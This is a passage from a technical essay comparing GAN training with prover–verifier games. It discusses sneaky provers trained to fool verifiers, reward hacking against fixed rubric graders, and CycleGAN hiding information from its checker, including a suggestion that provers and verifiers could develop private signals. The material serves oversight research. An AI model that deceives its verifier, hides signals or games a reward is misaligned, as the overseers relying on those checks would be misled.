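The way training data was selected also made training unstable. The verifier working alone and the verifier judging a debate between two provers both began by rejecting too many programs, and only attempts with a correct verdict went into the training data. If a verifier accepts 20% of good programs and rejects 95% of bad ones, then 1,000 programs, half of them good, add 100 acceptances and 475 rejections to the data. Training on that data would teach the verifier to reject even more. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's guesses with the true label, less often as training went on. Under every protocol, there were then fewer programs that the verifier judged wrongly in all ten attempts. The average accuracy of the verifier working alone rose substantially,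 while that of the protocols changed little, so part of the protocols' original advantage may have come from the lone verifier's faulty training.

Hammond and Adam-Day did not use their equilibrium-seeking methods in this experiment, and they acknowledge the gap between their theory and their training. Better verdicts don't show that the players reached an equilibrium.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train the two players of a prover–estimator debate, a format designed to stop a dishonest prover from hiding a flaw where nobody can find it. The prover broke a claim about a long text into smaller claims, the estimator gave each a probability of being true, and the prover chose which one to break down next. A stronger language model judged the last claim. Both players started from the same 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

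The abstract reports that the players converged to degenerate strategies, but the paper's measurements mostly show that they hardly learned. The prover's distance from its starting model stayed almost flat, and its average reward was mostly negative. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60% with no clear upward trend. In a sample debate, the smaller claims had little to do with the original one, and nearly all the estimator's probabilities were close to ½. Models with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better.

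Guan and Hou call the failure structural and not a matter of scale, yet they also list small models, limited computing power and noisy rewards as likely causes. Their main experiment ran for at most 100 iterations and updated the prover only every fifth iteration, which allows about 20 updates. Kirchner's prover trained for thousands of steps in each round. Guan and Hou say the result does not refute the protocol. The result is better evidence that the players can fail to start learning than that they converge to the wrong solution.

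### Why loss curves mislead

It is hard to tell from the usual training curves whether two players are approaching an equilibrium. In the Dirac-GAN, the loss is $\theta\psi$, which is 0 at the equilibrium. It is also 0 at $\theta = 0$, $\psi = 1$, when the discriminator is about to push the generator away from the equilibrium. As the players circle, the loss passes through 0 four times per turn, though neither player gets closer.

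In 2019, Grnarova, Levy and colleagues, in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed tracking the duality gap instead. This measures how much an ideal opponent could gain against each player in its current state. For a generator $G$ and a discriminator $D$ playing for the value $V$,

$$\text{gap}(G, D) = \max_{D'} V(D', G) - \min_{G'} V(D, G')$$

The gap is never negative, and it is zero at an equilibrium, where neither player has a weakness the other can exploit. In the Dirac-GAN with $\theta$ and $\psi$ limited to between −1 and 1, the gap is $|\theta| + |\psi|$. At $\theta = 0$, $\psi = 1$, the loss is 0 but the gap is 1.

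For real networks, Grnarova and colleagues estimate the gap by training two new opponents. They freeze the generator and train a copy of the discriminator against it, then freeze the discriminator and train a copy of the generator against it. They use separate parts of the data for the original training, for training the opponents and for measuring the result.

On simple two-dimensional data, the estimated gap fell to zero in runs that converged and stayed high or swung widely in runs that did not. On handwritten digits, the gap stayed flat but well above zero when the generator had settled on a single digit, so its level matters as well as its trend. In another run, the gap was low until about 40,000 steps and then rose as the generator collapsed, so a researcher tracking it would have known when to stop. The method's weakness is that training rarely finds the best possible opponent, and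 a search that ends too early makes the gap look smaller than it is.

The formula assumes that one player's loss is the other's gain. This is not true of a helpful prover and its verifier, but half of the test still applies. Anil and colleagues warned that a verifier can be accurate during training because it has learned to spot a habit of the prover's that reveals the answer. To check for this, they freeze the verifier and train an opponent against it, as Kirchner does with new sneaky provers.

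Kirchner's results show why this is necessary. The verifier's average score rises in every prover phase, whether or not the solutions improve. When the score was the whole reward, the researchers ended each round once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%, but a curve of the reward alone would have shown only improvement. They therefore count how many steps a sneaky prover needs before its wrong solutions score as highly as correct ones. A rising count suggests a sounder verifier, although the count, like the duality gap, depends on how well the attacker searches.

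## Discriminators and verifiers that learn the wrong features

A discriminator or verifier can score well in training without learning what its designers intended. It may memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. It may also rely on a spurious feature, such as a phrase that correct solutions happen to contain. Testing on held-out problems exposes memorisation but can miss reliance on a spurious feature if the same provers write the solutions. That reliance may show up only when the solutions come from a different author or the author's style changes.

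### BigGAN's discriminator

Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2019), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, trained GANs at a larger scale than anyone had before. Their model, BigGAN, was trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. To test whether the discriminator had memorised these photographs, they compared its accuracy on them with its accuracy on real photographs it had never seen. It classified more than 98% of the training photographs as real but only 50 to 55% of the new ones, about the same as random guessing. The result was similar for every regularisation method they used.

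Brock and colleagues considered this acceptable because they saw the discriminator's job as turning the training data into a useful signal for the generator, which it can do without generalising. BigGAN's pictures, the best of their time, support this view to a degree. Two standard remedies for overfitting, a smaller discriminator and dropout (switching off random parts of a network during training), made training worse. More data seems to have worked better, since BigGAN trained stably on a collection of 292 million images but tended to collapse on ImageNet.

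A verifier can't rely on memorization in this way. In Kirchner's procedure, the prover's reward comes from the verifier's scores on problems outside the verifier's training set, so a verifier that did no better than chance on new problems would give the prover no useful training signal.

### Detecting overfitting from the scores

Memorisation does more damage when real pictures are scarce. In *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020) trained StyleGAN2 on subsets of a collection of 70,000 face photographs. Every run started similarly, with the FID falling, but the FID eventually began to rise, and it did so sooner with smaller subsets.

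At first, the discriminator's raw outputs for real and generated pictures overlapped. They drifted apart as the discriminator grew more confident, and the FID began to rise at about the point where too little overlap remained. Held-out real photographs scored more and more like generated ones. The gradients also became cruder. The discriminator came to depend on a few features, which the generator could satisfy while producing nonsense in other respects.

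Karras and colleagues turned these observations into two measures of overfitting:

$$r_v = \frac{m_{\text{train}} - m_{\text{held-out}}}{m_{\text{train}} - m_{\text{fake}}} \qquad\qquad r_t = s_+ - s_-$$

Here $m$ is the discriminator's average score for each group of pictures, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the shares of training pictures that get positive and negative scores. Both measures are 0 when there is no overfitting and 1 when it is complete. Suppose the average score is 2 for training pictures, −1 for held-out pictures and −2 for generated ones. Then $r_v$ is 3/4, because the held-out average is three quarters of the way from the training average to the generated one. The other measure, $r_t$, uses only the scores of training pictures. If 80% are positive and 20% are negative, $r_t$ is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. It needs no held-out pictures, which helps when pictures are scarce, and the researchers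 used it for most of their tests.

### Augmentation and leaks

The usual way to stop an image classifier from overfitting is augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as rotated or recoloured ones. In a GAN, if the altered copies count as real data, the generator learns to produce altered pictures too.

Karras and colleagues avoided this with adaptive discriminator augmentation (ADA), which randomly alters the pictures the discriminator sees, both real and generated, even while the generator is learning from the discriminator. Each kind of alteration happens with probability $p$, which starts at 0. After every four batches, the program checks for overfitting and raises $p$ slightly if $r_t$ is above its target of 0.6, or lowers $p$ if $r_t$ is below the target.

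The discriminator then almost never sees an unaltered photograph, but the generator can still learn to make normal ones. Suppose that all the real faces are upright, and so is a share $u$ of the generated ones. With probability $p$, the program turns a picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random. The shares of upright pictures that reach the discriminator are

$$\text{real: } (1-p) + \tfrac{p}{4} \qquad\qquad \text{generated: } (1-p)\,u + \tfrac{p}{4}$$

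The shares differ by $(1-p)(1-u)$. When $p$ is below 1, the generator can make them equal only by drawing every face upright ($u = 1$). When $p = 1$, the shares are equal whatever the generator draws, so the rotation leaks into its pictures.

In practice, leaks begin before $p$ reaches 1. If the generator never drew an upright face, then at $p = 0.8$ upright faces would make up 40% of the augmented real images and 20% of the augmented generated ones, which is easy to detect. At $p = 0.99$ the shares would be about 26% and 25%, and a discriminator that learns from finite batches could easily miss the difference. In the experiments, the faces always came out upright when $p$ stayed below about 0.85, and Karras and colleagues concluded that leaks are unlikely below 0.8.

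An alteration can destroy individual pictures and still be safe, as long as it preserves the differences between the real and generated distributions. For example, blanking out 90% of the pictures would be safe because the other 10% would still show what the originals look like.

### Gains by dataset

Augmentation helps less as the amount of training data grows. With 2,000 faces, strong augmentation gave the best results. With 10,000, high values of $p$ helped less, and with 140,000 (the full collection plus its mirror images), every kind of augmentation made the results worse. Without augmentation, the generated faces were generally poor when there were fewer than 30,000 training pictures, but with ADA they were still reasonable at 5,000.

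The table shows results for other collections, with each network trained from scratch. It reports the kernel inception distance (KID) as well as FID, because FID becomes unreliable when there are few real pictures to compare against. Lower values are better for both.

| Collection | Training pictures | FID without and with ADA | KID × 1,000 without and with ADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in museum artworks | 1,336 | 57.26 → 18.22 | 35.66 → 2.41 |
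| Breast cancer tissue | 1,944 | 97.72 → 15.71 | 89.76 → 2.88 |
| Wild animals | 4,738 | 3.48 → 3.05 | 0.77 → 0.45 |
| Dogs | 4,739 | 19.37 → 7.40 | 9.62 → 1.16 |
| Cats | 5,153 | 5.13 → 3.55 | 1.54 → 0.66 |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures of ten kinds of object) | 50,000 | 8.32 → 5.33 | – |

The gains were largest on the two smallest collections, but size does not fully explain them. The three animal collections are about equally large, yet ADA reduced the KID by a factor of eight for dogs and by a factor of less than two for wild animals.

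A later survey, *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), reports that ADA eliminated overfitting even on small datasets. The run with 2,000 faces suggests a limit, because the FID began to worsen once $p$ passed about 0.5, and by the end the program was applying the alterations almost all the time, beyond the safe range.

### What a verifier can run out of

A prover can write any number of solutions for a verifier to train on, but the supply of problems with known answers is limited. For example, one problem asks for the age of a girl's father, and the answer is 45. Every solution labelled correct ends in 45, however many the prover writes. A verifier that has memorised this number can separate correct from incorrect solutions to the problem perfectly without using any of the reasoning.

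In Kirchner's design, the prover and the verifier train on separate problem sets, so the verifier can't use memorised answers to score the prover. If they trained on the same problems, a verifier that had memorised the answers would accurately reward the prover for being right, but not for writing an argument that a reader can check. With separate sets, the verifier's scores are informative only if it has learned something more general.

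The split doesn't stop the verifier from memorising its own half, but having more problems makes this harder. Kirchner and colleagues added their 100,000 synthetic problems so that a shortage of data would not limit training. ChatGPT generated these problems, so some of the answers may be wrong, but in a preliminary check, verifiers trained on synthetic problems had similar test accuracy to those trained on real ones. The split may also be slightly imperfect, because the text used to fine-tune the prover before the first round included some of the public training problems. If the verifier's starting model learned from the same text, it may have already seen a few of the problems on which it later scored the prover.

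Of Karras's two measures, only the one that uses held-out examples would work for a verifier. In a GAN, a widening gap between the scores of real and generated pictures is a warning sign, because the generated pictures should be getting harder to recognise. But a verifier that gives correct and incorrect solutions very different scores may be right. To find out whether it has memorised its training problems, researchers would have to compare how well it separates correct from incorrect solutions on those problems and on new ones.

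Augmentation should be simpler for a verifier than for a discriminator. Changing the names and numbers throughout a word problem gives a new problem whose answer a program can compute. Leaks like those Karras found are not a concern, because the prover does not learn to imitate the verifier's training data.

Other GAN remedies would harm a verifier. *Deceive D* (2021) measures overfitting as ADA does, but instead of altering the pictures, it presents some of the generated ones to the discriminator as real. This keeps the discriminator from becoming overconfident, and the false labels are tolerable because generated pictures are supposed to become indistinguishable from real ones. The equivalent for a verifier would be to label some wrong solutions as correct. Those solutions would still be wrong at the end of training, so the verifier would learn errors.

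### Judging another model's solutions

A verifier that has learned to check mathematics should also be able to judge solutions by a model it did not train on. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained two versions of each of three language models on about 17,000 mathematics problems. One version learned to solve the problems, and the other learned only to judge whether its own solutions were correct. Both versions and the original model then judged solutions by a different model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

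| Judge | Accuracy before training | After training to solve problems | After training to judge its own solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.58% | 45.95% | 62.31% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.82% | 55.19% | 65.69% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.46% | 68.84% | 69.50% |

All three models became better at judging the other model's work, so at least part of what they learned was not specific to their own writing. The smallest model gained the most. For the largest, learning to judge gave only 0.66 points more than learning to solve, so most of its gain may have come from being better at mathematics.

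The table has no matching scores for the models' own solutions, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the judges lose when the author changes. The change of author was also fairly small, since DeepSeek's model is a fine-tuned Qwen model. None of the solutions came from a prover that was trained to fool the judge.

Another test by Chen and colleagues separates errors from authorship somewhat better. GPT-4.1 inserted mistakes into partial solutions by the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the trained models had to continue from there. The model trained to judge recovered significantly more often than the model trained to solve problems. This is evidence that the judging model had learned to notice errors, though the test measured final answers and not the model's verdicts.

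Chen and colleagues guarded against both kinds of wrong feature. They drew each training batch from many different problems so that the judge would not overfit to a few of them, and they balanced each batch between correct and incorrect solutions. Without this balance, a judge could do well by labeling almost everything incorrect early in training and almost everything correct later, as the model's accuracy improved.

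### How style gives away the answer

V, Rathee and Anand (2025) warn in *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* that some trained verifiers learn spurious correlations, features that raise the reward without making a solution more correct. Kirchner's game creates a particularly strong one. From the second round on, the verifier trains partly on solutions that earlier provers wrote in their helpful and sneaky roles. The helpful solutions are mostly correct and the sneaky ones mostly incorrect, so if they also differ in style, the verifier can predict correctness from style, which is much easier than checking the mathematics.

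Kirchner and colleagues gave it equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each earlier prover, but this does not remove the correlation, because a single prover plays both roles. Suppose that a prover writes 1,000 solutions in each role:

| Role | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 900 | 100 |
| Sneaky | 100 | 900 |

The prover has written 1,000 correct and 1,000 incorrect solutions, so its labels are balanced. A verifier that recognised the role from the style and ignored everything else would still be right 90% of the time.

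To see how easily a network could tell the roles apart, Kirchner and colleagues saved a copy of the prover every 400 steps and collected equal numbers of helpful and sneaky solutions from it. For each copy, they trained a new, very small classifier to predict which role had produced a solution. They did not give the classifier any information about whether the solutions were correct.

They scored the classifiers by ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of helpful solutions a classifier identifies against the share of sneaky ones it mistakes for helpful, at every threshold. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen helpful solution gets a higher "helpful" score than a randomly chosen sneaky one. For example, if three helpful solutions score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and three sneaky ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the helpful solution scores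 higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the ROC AUC is 0.89. A perfect classifier gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Under the signed reward (SRC), which puts convincingness first, even a tiny classifier could tell the two roles apart almost perfectly by the end of the first round, with a ROC AUC close to 1. This became harder in later rounds, and in the last round the ROC AUC stayed close to 0.5. Under the correctness-gated reward (CGC), which puts the ground-truth label first, the roles stayed easy to tell apart throughout training.

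CGC also gave worse results in the game itself. In each round, the team trained the prover until fewer than 5% of its sneaky solutions were correct and the incorrect ones scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct solutions. The number of steps this took did not rise consistently over the rounds. Within a round, the sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly under CGC, but its solutions became convincing more slowly than under SRC.

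Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the difference in style caused these poor results. The comparison fits this but doesn't test it directly, because the two rewards also differ in other ways and the team had tuned the mixture of old and new solutions for SRC. They also note that CGC might just have needed more rounds.

The paper does not explain why SRC brings the styles together. One possible reason is that SRC gives every solution with a below-average score a reward of −1, whichever role wrote it. Both roles then learn to avoid whatever the verifier scores low, which may make their writing similar. Under CGC, the penalty depends on whether the solution is correct, so training pushes the roles in opposite directions from the start.

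### The same clue in a GAN

Suppose every generated picture has a faint grey line along one edge and no real photograph does. A discriminator that relied on this line would be doing its job, because the line is perfect evidence of whether a picture is real or generated, which is all the discriminator has to judge. Relying on the line would also improve the generator, which would learn to leave it out and so move closer to the real data.

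How well a mark predicts whether a solution is correct depends on which prover is writing. With the invented figures above, 90% of solutions in the helpful style are correct, so a verifier that judges by style will score them highly. Now suppose a new sneaky prover removes the mark from its solutions by learning the helpful style, and writes another 1,000 solutions in it, all wrong. Only 900 of the 2,000 solutions in this style, or 45%, are then correct, but the frozen verifier still scores them as highly as before.

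This can still be useful, because the deceptive solutions go into the next verifier's training data, where style is no longer a reliable guide, so training gives more weight to checking the mathematics. The falling ROC AUC under SRC is consistent with this process repeating over the rounds. But the process is not automatic, because the sneaky prover also gets a higher reward under CGC when its wrong solutions score highly, and the styles did not converge there.

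The classifier that scored a ROC AUC near 0.5 was very small, so the result rules out obvious differences between the two roles' solutions but not subtler ones that a larger verifier could find. In later rounds, the sneaky prover also needed more steps before its accuracy fell below 10%, so both roles were producing a fair number of correct solutions for more of the round. This may be part of the reason they were hard to tell apart.

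Another of Kirchner's tests gives more direct evidence that the verifier learned about correctness. For each problem, the team took solutions written by the current helpful prover, half correct and half incorrect, and checked whether the one the verifier scored highest was correct. All the solutions came from one model in one role, so the verifier could not do well just by recognising the role. The highest-scoring solution was correct more often in later rounds. However, the prover also changed between rounds, so part of the improvement may have come from solutions that were easier to judge.

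### Keeping the verifier from learning style

Kirchner's loss already compares only solutions to the same problem, so scoring easy problems higher than hard ones doesn't lower the verifier's loss. Stricter matching would also require the correct and incorrect solutions in each pair to come from the same prover in the same role.

Iterative Goodharting, the version of the game in which the prover's only reward is the verifier's score, comes close to this because it has no roles. The correct and incorrect solutions all come from the same prover at different points in its training. In most cases, the prover needed more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. But when Kirchner and colleagues attacked these verifiers with sneaky provers that used the other two rewards, the verifiers had become more robust only in some cases. In a small pilot study with some design flaws, people judged the solutions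 no more accurately after three rounds than after one. Even without roles, each round continues until the prover's accuracy falls below 20%, so the style of its late solutions may be a sign that they are wrong, unless the training data contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each stage.

Researchers can make closer pairs by inserting an error into a correct solution. The two solutions then share almost all their wording, so style is of little use in telling them apart. *A Survey on Generative Modeling with Limited Data* (2023) describes a GAN method, ANDA, that similarly distorts real pictures and gives them to the discriminator as fakes. However, the inserted errors may all be of a few kinds. If a program changes one number in the middle of a solution, the next line no longer follows from the changed line. A verifier trained on such pairs might learn to detect lines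 that don't follow and miss the error in a solution that is based on a misreading of the problem but is consistent from then on.

Balancing the labels within each role would also break the link between role and correctness. In the example, the researchers would keep 100 correct and 100 incorrect solutions from each role, so a verifier that judged by style alone would be right only half the time. They would discard the other 1,600 of the 2,000 solutions, including most of the sneaky prover's successful deceptions. The better each prover got at its role, the more solutions they would have to discard or generate.

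A more forceful approach would be to train the verifier to ignore style by requiring it to give the same score to a solution and a reworded copy. Karras and colleagues show a problem with similar training in GANs. Balanced consistency regularisation, an earlier method, trained the discriminator to give a picture and a slightly shifted copy the same score. The discriminator therefore did not penalise the generator for shifting its faces, and they came out in randomly shifted positions. Similarly, a verifier that ignored style would not reward the prover for writing well, which would defeat much of the purpose of the training.

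The remaining option is to change the prover's reward to keep the roles from drifting apart. SRC appears to do this indirectly. A more direct method would be to train a role classifier alongside the prover and subtract a penalty from the prover's reward whenever the classifier guesses the role correctly. This would put a small GAN inside the prover–verifier game, and the classifier would have to be too weak to check the mathematics. If the helpful prover were always right and the sneaky prover always wrong, a strong classifier could identify the role just by checking for an error, and the prover would be penalized for the one difference the verifier is supposed to learn.

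## Generators and provers that exploit blind spots

A discriminator or verifier that relies on the wrong features will give high scores to some bad outputs. Training a generator or prover on those scores makes such outputs more common, even when a person can immediately see the flaw. More training can teach the discriminator or verifier to recognise flaws it has not seen before, unless its architecture discards the evidence needed to detect them.

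### Droplets in StyleGAN

StyleGAN left a blob like a water droplet in most of its pictures. *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN* (Karras, Laine and colleagues, 2019) traced the blob to the generator's feature maps, the grids of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The droplet appeared at a resolution of about 64 by 64 and grew stronger at higher resolutions. It was present in the feature maps even when it wasn't obvious in the finished picture. It was missing in perhaps one picture in a thousand, and those pictures were severely corrupted.

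The cause was a normalisation step that rescales every feature map to a standard average and spread, which erases how strong one map is compared with another. Karras and colleagues suggest that the generator learned to get around this by producing a spike. Suppose a map has 4,096 values, half of them +1 and half −1. Multiplying them all by ten makes no difference, because the normalisation divides by ten again. But if a single value rises to 640, the standard deviation goes from 1 to about 10, and the normalisation shrinks every other value to roughly a tenth. The height of one spike therefore controls the strength of the rest of the map, and the spike shows up as a droplet.

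When the researchers removed the normalisation, the droplets disappeared, which supports this explanation. They still wanted some normalisation, because it lets users combine the styles of different pictures. Their redesign, which became part of StyleGAN2, divides each layer's weights by the spread they should produce on average:

$$w''_{ijk} = \frac{w'_{ijk}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,k} (w'_{ijk})^2 + \epsilon}}$$

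Here $w'$ are the layer's weights after scaling by the chosen style, $i$ and $j$ index the input and output maps, $k$ runs over positions in the filter, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The divisor depends only on the weights, so a spike in the map no longer changes it.

The FID only changed from 4.40 to 4.39, so a standard measure of quality barely reflected a fault that many people had noticed. Karras and colleagues also show pairs of generators with the same FID but markedly different quality. They suspect that the image classifier used to compute FID relies more on texture than on shape.

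"Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN" calls it "puzzling" that the droplets survived, since the discriminator should have been able to detect them. The corrupted pictures suggest that removing a droplet may have ruined the rest of the picture, so no small change to the generator would have improved its score from the discriminator. If so, removing the droplets would have required redesigning the generator, and a better discriminator would not have helped.

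### Faint frequencies

Any picture can be broken down into wave patterns. Low frequencies carry broad areas of light and shade, and high frequencies carry fine detail. By 2021, several groups had found that a simple program could easily identify GAN-generated pictures from their high frequencies, even when the pictures were good enough to fool people. *Exploring The Effect of High-frequency Components in GANs Training* (2021) summarises one explanation, which is that the flaw came from the discriminator's downsampling layers, which shrink the picture as it passes through the network.

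Downsampling can hide a flaw from a discriminator. In a simplified example, a checkerboard block of four pixels with brightnesses of 0.4, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4 has the same average, 0.5, as a plain grey block. A discriminator that received only the averages would give both blocks the same score. The gradient of that score would also be the same for all four pixels, so the generator could learn to brighten or darken the block but never to remove the pattern. Real discriminators are only partly blind to such patterns because they apply learned filters before they downsample, and these filters can preserve some of the pattern.

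*On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models* (Schwarz, Liao and Geiger, 2021) tested discriminators without a generator. Each discriminator compared ten real images with ten fakes, and its gradients adjusted the fakes' pixels directly. On artificial images with equally strong low and high frequencies, the fakes acquired both at about the same speed. The discriminators did poorly on faint frequencies, whether high or low. High frequencies are faint in photographs, so discriminators had seemed blind to high frequencies in general.

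All the discriminators that used downsampling left artifacts in the fakes, while a plain network without it produced reasonably good copies but is hard to scale up to large pictures. Schwarz and colleagues also showed that a generator could remove its own checkerboard patterns if its loss penalised them strongly enough, so the generator's design could not be the whole explanation.

They then tried adding a second discriminator that judges only a picture's spectrum, which is the strength of each frequency in it. They fine-tuned existing StyleGAN2 models with it and trained a classifier to tell real pictures from generated ones by their spectra. An accuracy of 50% would mean the classifier could only guess.

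| Pictures | Classifier accuracy before and after | FID before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 92% → 80% | 6.5 → 8.4 |
| Dogs | 92% → 66% | 7.4 → 12.1 |
| Faces | 99% → 94% | 2.8 → 3.1 |

The spectra became more realistic, but the pictures got worse as measured by FID. The second discriminator also has a blind spot. A spectrum records how strong each frequency is but not where it occurs, so very different pictures can have the same spectrum. When a discriminator's architecture hides an artifact, researchers have to change the architecture or its input, and the change may hide other artifacts.

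### Information hidden in CycleGAN's maps

CycleGAN trains two generators in opposite directions, for example one that turns aerial photographs into maps and another that turns maps into aerial photographs. Discriminators check that the maps look like maps and the photographs like photographs. A separate reconstruction loss compares each original photograph with the one produced by converting it to a map and back.

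Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, noticed that the returned photographs contained details that weren't visible in the maps. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back perfectly, although the map showed the roof as solid grey. The first generator had hidden the dots in the map as a faint high-frequency signal. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256 to the map, or compressing it as a JPEG, disrupted the reconstruction almost completely.

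The reconstruction loss rewarded hiding information in the map. Many different photographs match the same map, so a map with no hidden signal can't contain enough information to restore the original photograph. The discriminator contributed only by failing to penalise the signal. The second generator learned to decode the signal, since over training it needed smaller changes to a map to produce a chosen photograph.

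*High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) describes a later attempt to prevent this. Flipping, recolouring and rotating the pictures did not stop a similar model from hiding information. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the pictures still lacked fine detail.

A helpful prover and its verifier could develop a private signal in the same way, because both benefit when the verifier recognises a correct solution. The verifier would then look accurate until anyone else used the signal.

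### Attacking a frozen verifier directly

Anil and colleagues designed their frozen-verifier test partly to expose such signals, which they call the prover's "tell". One of the test's two attacks trains the prover further. The other starts with the prover's message and adjusts it directly, using the optimisation algorithm L-BFGS, to raise the verifier's score for "yes".

The second attack searches separately for each input, so it doesn't depend on what a prover network can learn. It works because the messages are lists of real numbers, which the attack can adjust by following gradients. Written solutions are discrete text, so attackers of language models usually have to rely on trial and error.

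The verifier trained in the prover–verifier game withstood both attacks and still accepted every true claim. The one trained with a fully cooperative prover also accepted every true claim, so its reported precision of 0 can't be precision in the usual sense. The paper's captions call the measure specificity, the share of false claims that a verifier rejects. A specificity of 0 would mean that this verifier accepted every false claim as well.

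Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier may accept some false proofs that are hard to find. L-BFGS improves a message step by step, so it can miss a successful message that looks quite different from the starting one. The tasks were also tiny, and a page of text leaves far more room for a false argument.

### Separately trained sneaky provers

In Kirchner and colleagues' training runs, the sneaky prover needed more steps to fool the verifier in later rounds. But it shared its weights with the helpful prover, so interference between the two roles might have caused the slowdown. To rule this out, the team froze verifiers from five rounds and trained new provers against them in the sneaky role only.

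They used all three rewards. Under SRC and CGC, an attack counted as successful when 95% of the prover's solutions were wrong and the wrong ones scored as highly, on average, as the helpful prover's correct solutions from the same round. When the verifier's score was the whole reward, an attack counted as successful once the prover's accuracy fell below 20%.

The attacks generally took more steps against verifiers from later rounds. Only the SRC and score-only attacks kept succeeding until round 4 against verifiers with a thousandth of the prover's compute. The team trained these verifiers with SRC, so the verifiers' resistance to the other two rewards is some evidence that they had learned more than how to resist SRC attacks.

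Each attack had a limit of 8,000 steps, so a failed attack shows only that 8,000 steps weren't enough, and another thousand might have been. The success criterion also depends on average scores. Suppose correct solutions score 2, while half the wrong ones score 3 and the other half score −3. The wrong solutions average 0, so the attack counts as a failure, even though half of them score higher than a correct solution. Kirchner and colleagues describe their attacks as far from complete and recommend adding standard ones, including attacks that use the verifier's internal workings.

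The best-of-$n$ test, in which the verifier picks the best of $n$ solutions from the helpful prover, is another way to look for blind spots. The team collected up to 2,560 solutions per problem and gave the verifier $n$ at a time, half of them correct, so guessing would be right half the time for any $n$. A larger $n$ makes the test harder if a few wrong solutions get extremely high scores. If 1% of wrong solutions did, at least one would appear in 1% of trials at $n = 2$ but in 63% at $n = 200$.

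Accuracy on this test rose over the rounds. But the test can use only problems for which the prover has written at least $n/2$ solutions of each kind, so at high $n$ it excludes problems the prover almost always gets right or wrong.

The wrong solutions that still fooled the verifier became subtler. Early ones often had several obvious mistakes. When GPT-4 rated short portions of later ones, the worst portion still scored very low, but the average score rose, so most of the argument was sound and the error was confined to one place. In one example, the prover translated the problem into the wrong equation.

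Human contractors working under a time limit also judged sneaky solutions less accurately in later rounds, after comparatively high accuracy at first. This is weak evidence because it comes from a pilot study, which Kirchner and colleagues warn had design flaws. If the result holds, fewer deceptive solutions would pass the verifier, but people would be less likely to catch the ones that do. The team suggests that such solutions could help train models to criticise other models' work.

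### Training on the verifier's score alone

Iterative Goodharting tests more directly whether a verifier can learn from its mistakes. The prover's only reward is the verifier's score. Each round ran until the prover's accuracy collapsed, and the next verifier then trained on solutions from every saved version of that prover.

In later rounds, the prover generally trained for longer before its accuracy collapsed. The exception was with the verifier that had a thousandth of the prover's compute, which lost some of its robustness during training. Among verifiers with up to a hundredth of the prover's compute, larger ones needed fewer rounds before the prover could train for 8,000 steps without a collapse. Larger verifiers also let the prover reach a higher peak accuracy.

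So retraining did remove blind spots that the prover had exploited, though it protected the verifier less reliably against sneaky provers with other rewards.

### Rubric verifiers that never change

Two studies show what can happen when nobody retrains the verifier. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained provers to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain, and a fixed language model decided which items the answer satisfied. Three stronger models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the same answers as a reference panel, but their grades were not used in training.

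The researchers compared a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. To measure exploitation, they looked at the rubric items that the verifier had begun to credit since the last check, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these that all three panel members rejected:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of newly credited items that the whole panel rejects}}{\text{weight of all newly credited items}}$$

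If the verifier newly credits items with weights of 5, 3 and 2, and the whole panel rejects only the item with weight 3, the rate is 30%.

| Verifier | Subject | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Strong | Science | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

With the weak verifier, the training reward kept rising after the panel's grades had levelled off. The prover's score on HealthBench, an independent medical benchmark, also diverged from the reward. It peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score of the prover trained with the strong verifier was still improving at the end of training. Larger provers showed the same pattern.

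The verifiers made a few kinds of error repeatedly. They gave credit when an answer met only some parts of a requirement, implied a claim without stating it, or was on roughly the right topic. The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The provers seem to have exploited common weaknesses more and more often without discovering new ones.

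The panel is an imperfect standard, although its members agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with each other. Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a panel, based on how much the prover's answers depended on seeing the rubric in its prompt. A prover that has learned the rubric should write nearly the same answer without it. In all four runs, this dependence was lowest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's grades peaked, while the weak verifier's score gave no signal to stop.

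Even the strong verifier could not make up for what the rubrics left out. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained prover's answers, but judges who didn't preferred the original model's. The trained prover's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including particular content, which may have encouraged long answers full of claims, though the evidence for this is only correlational.

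### Degraded verifiers and an exact score

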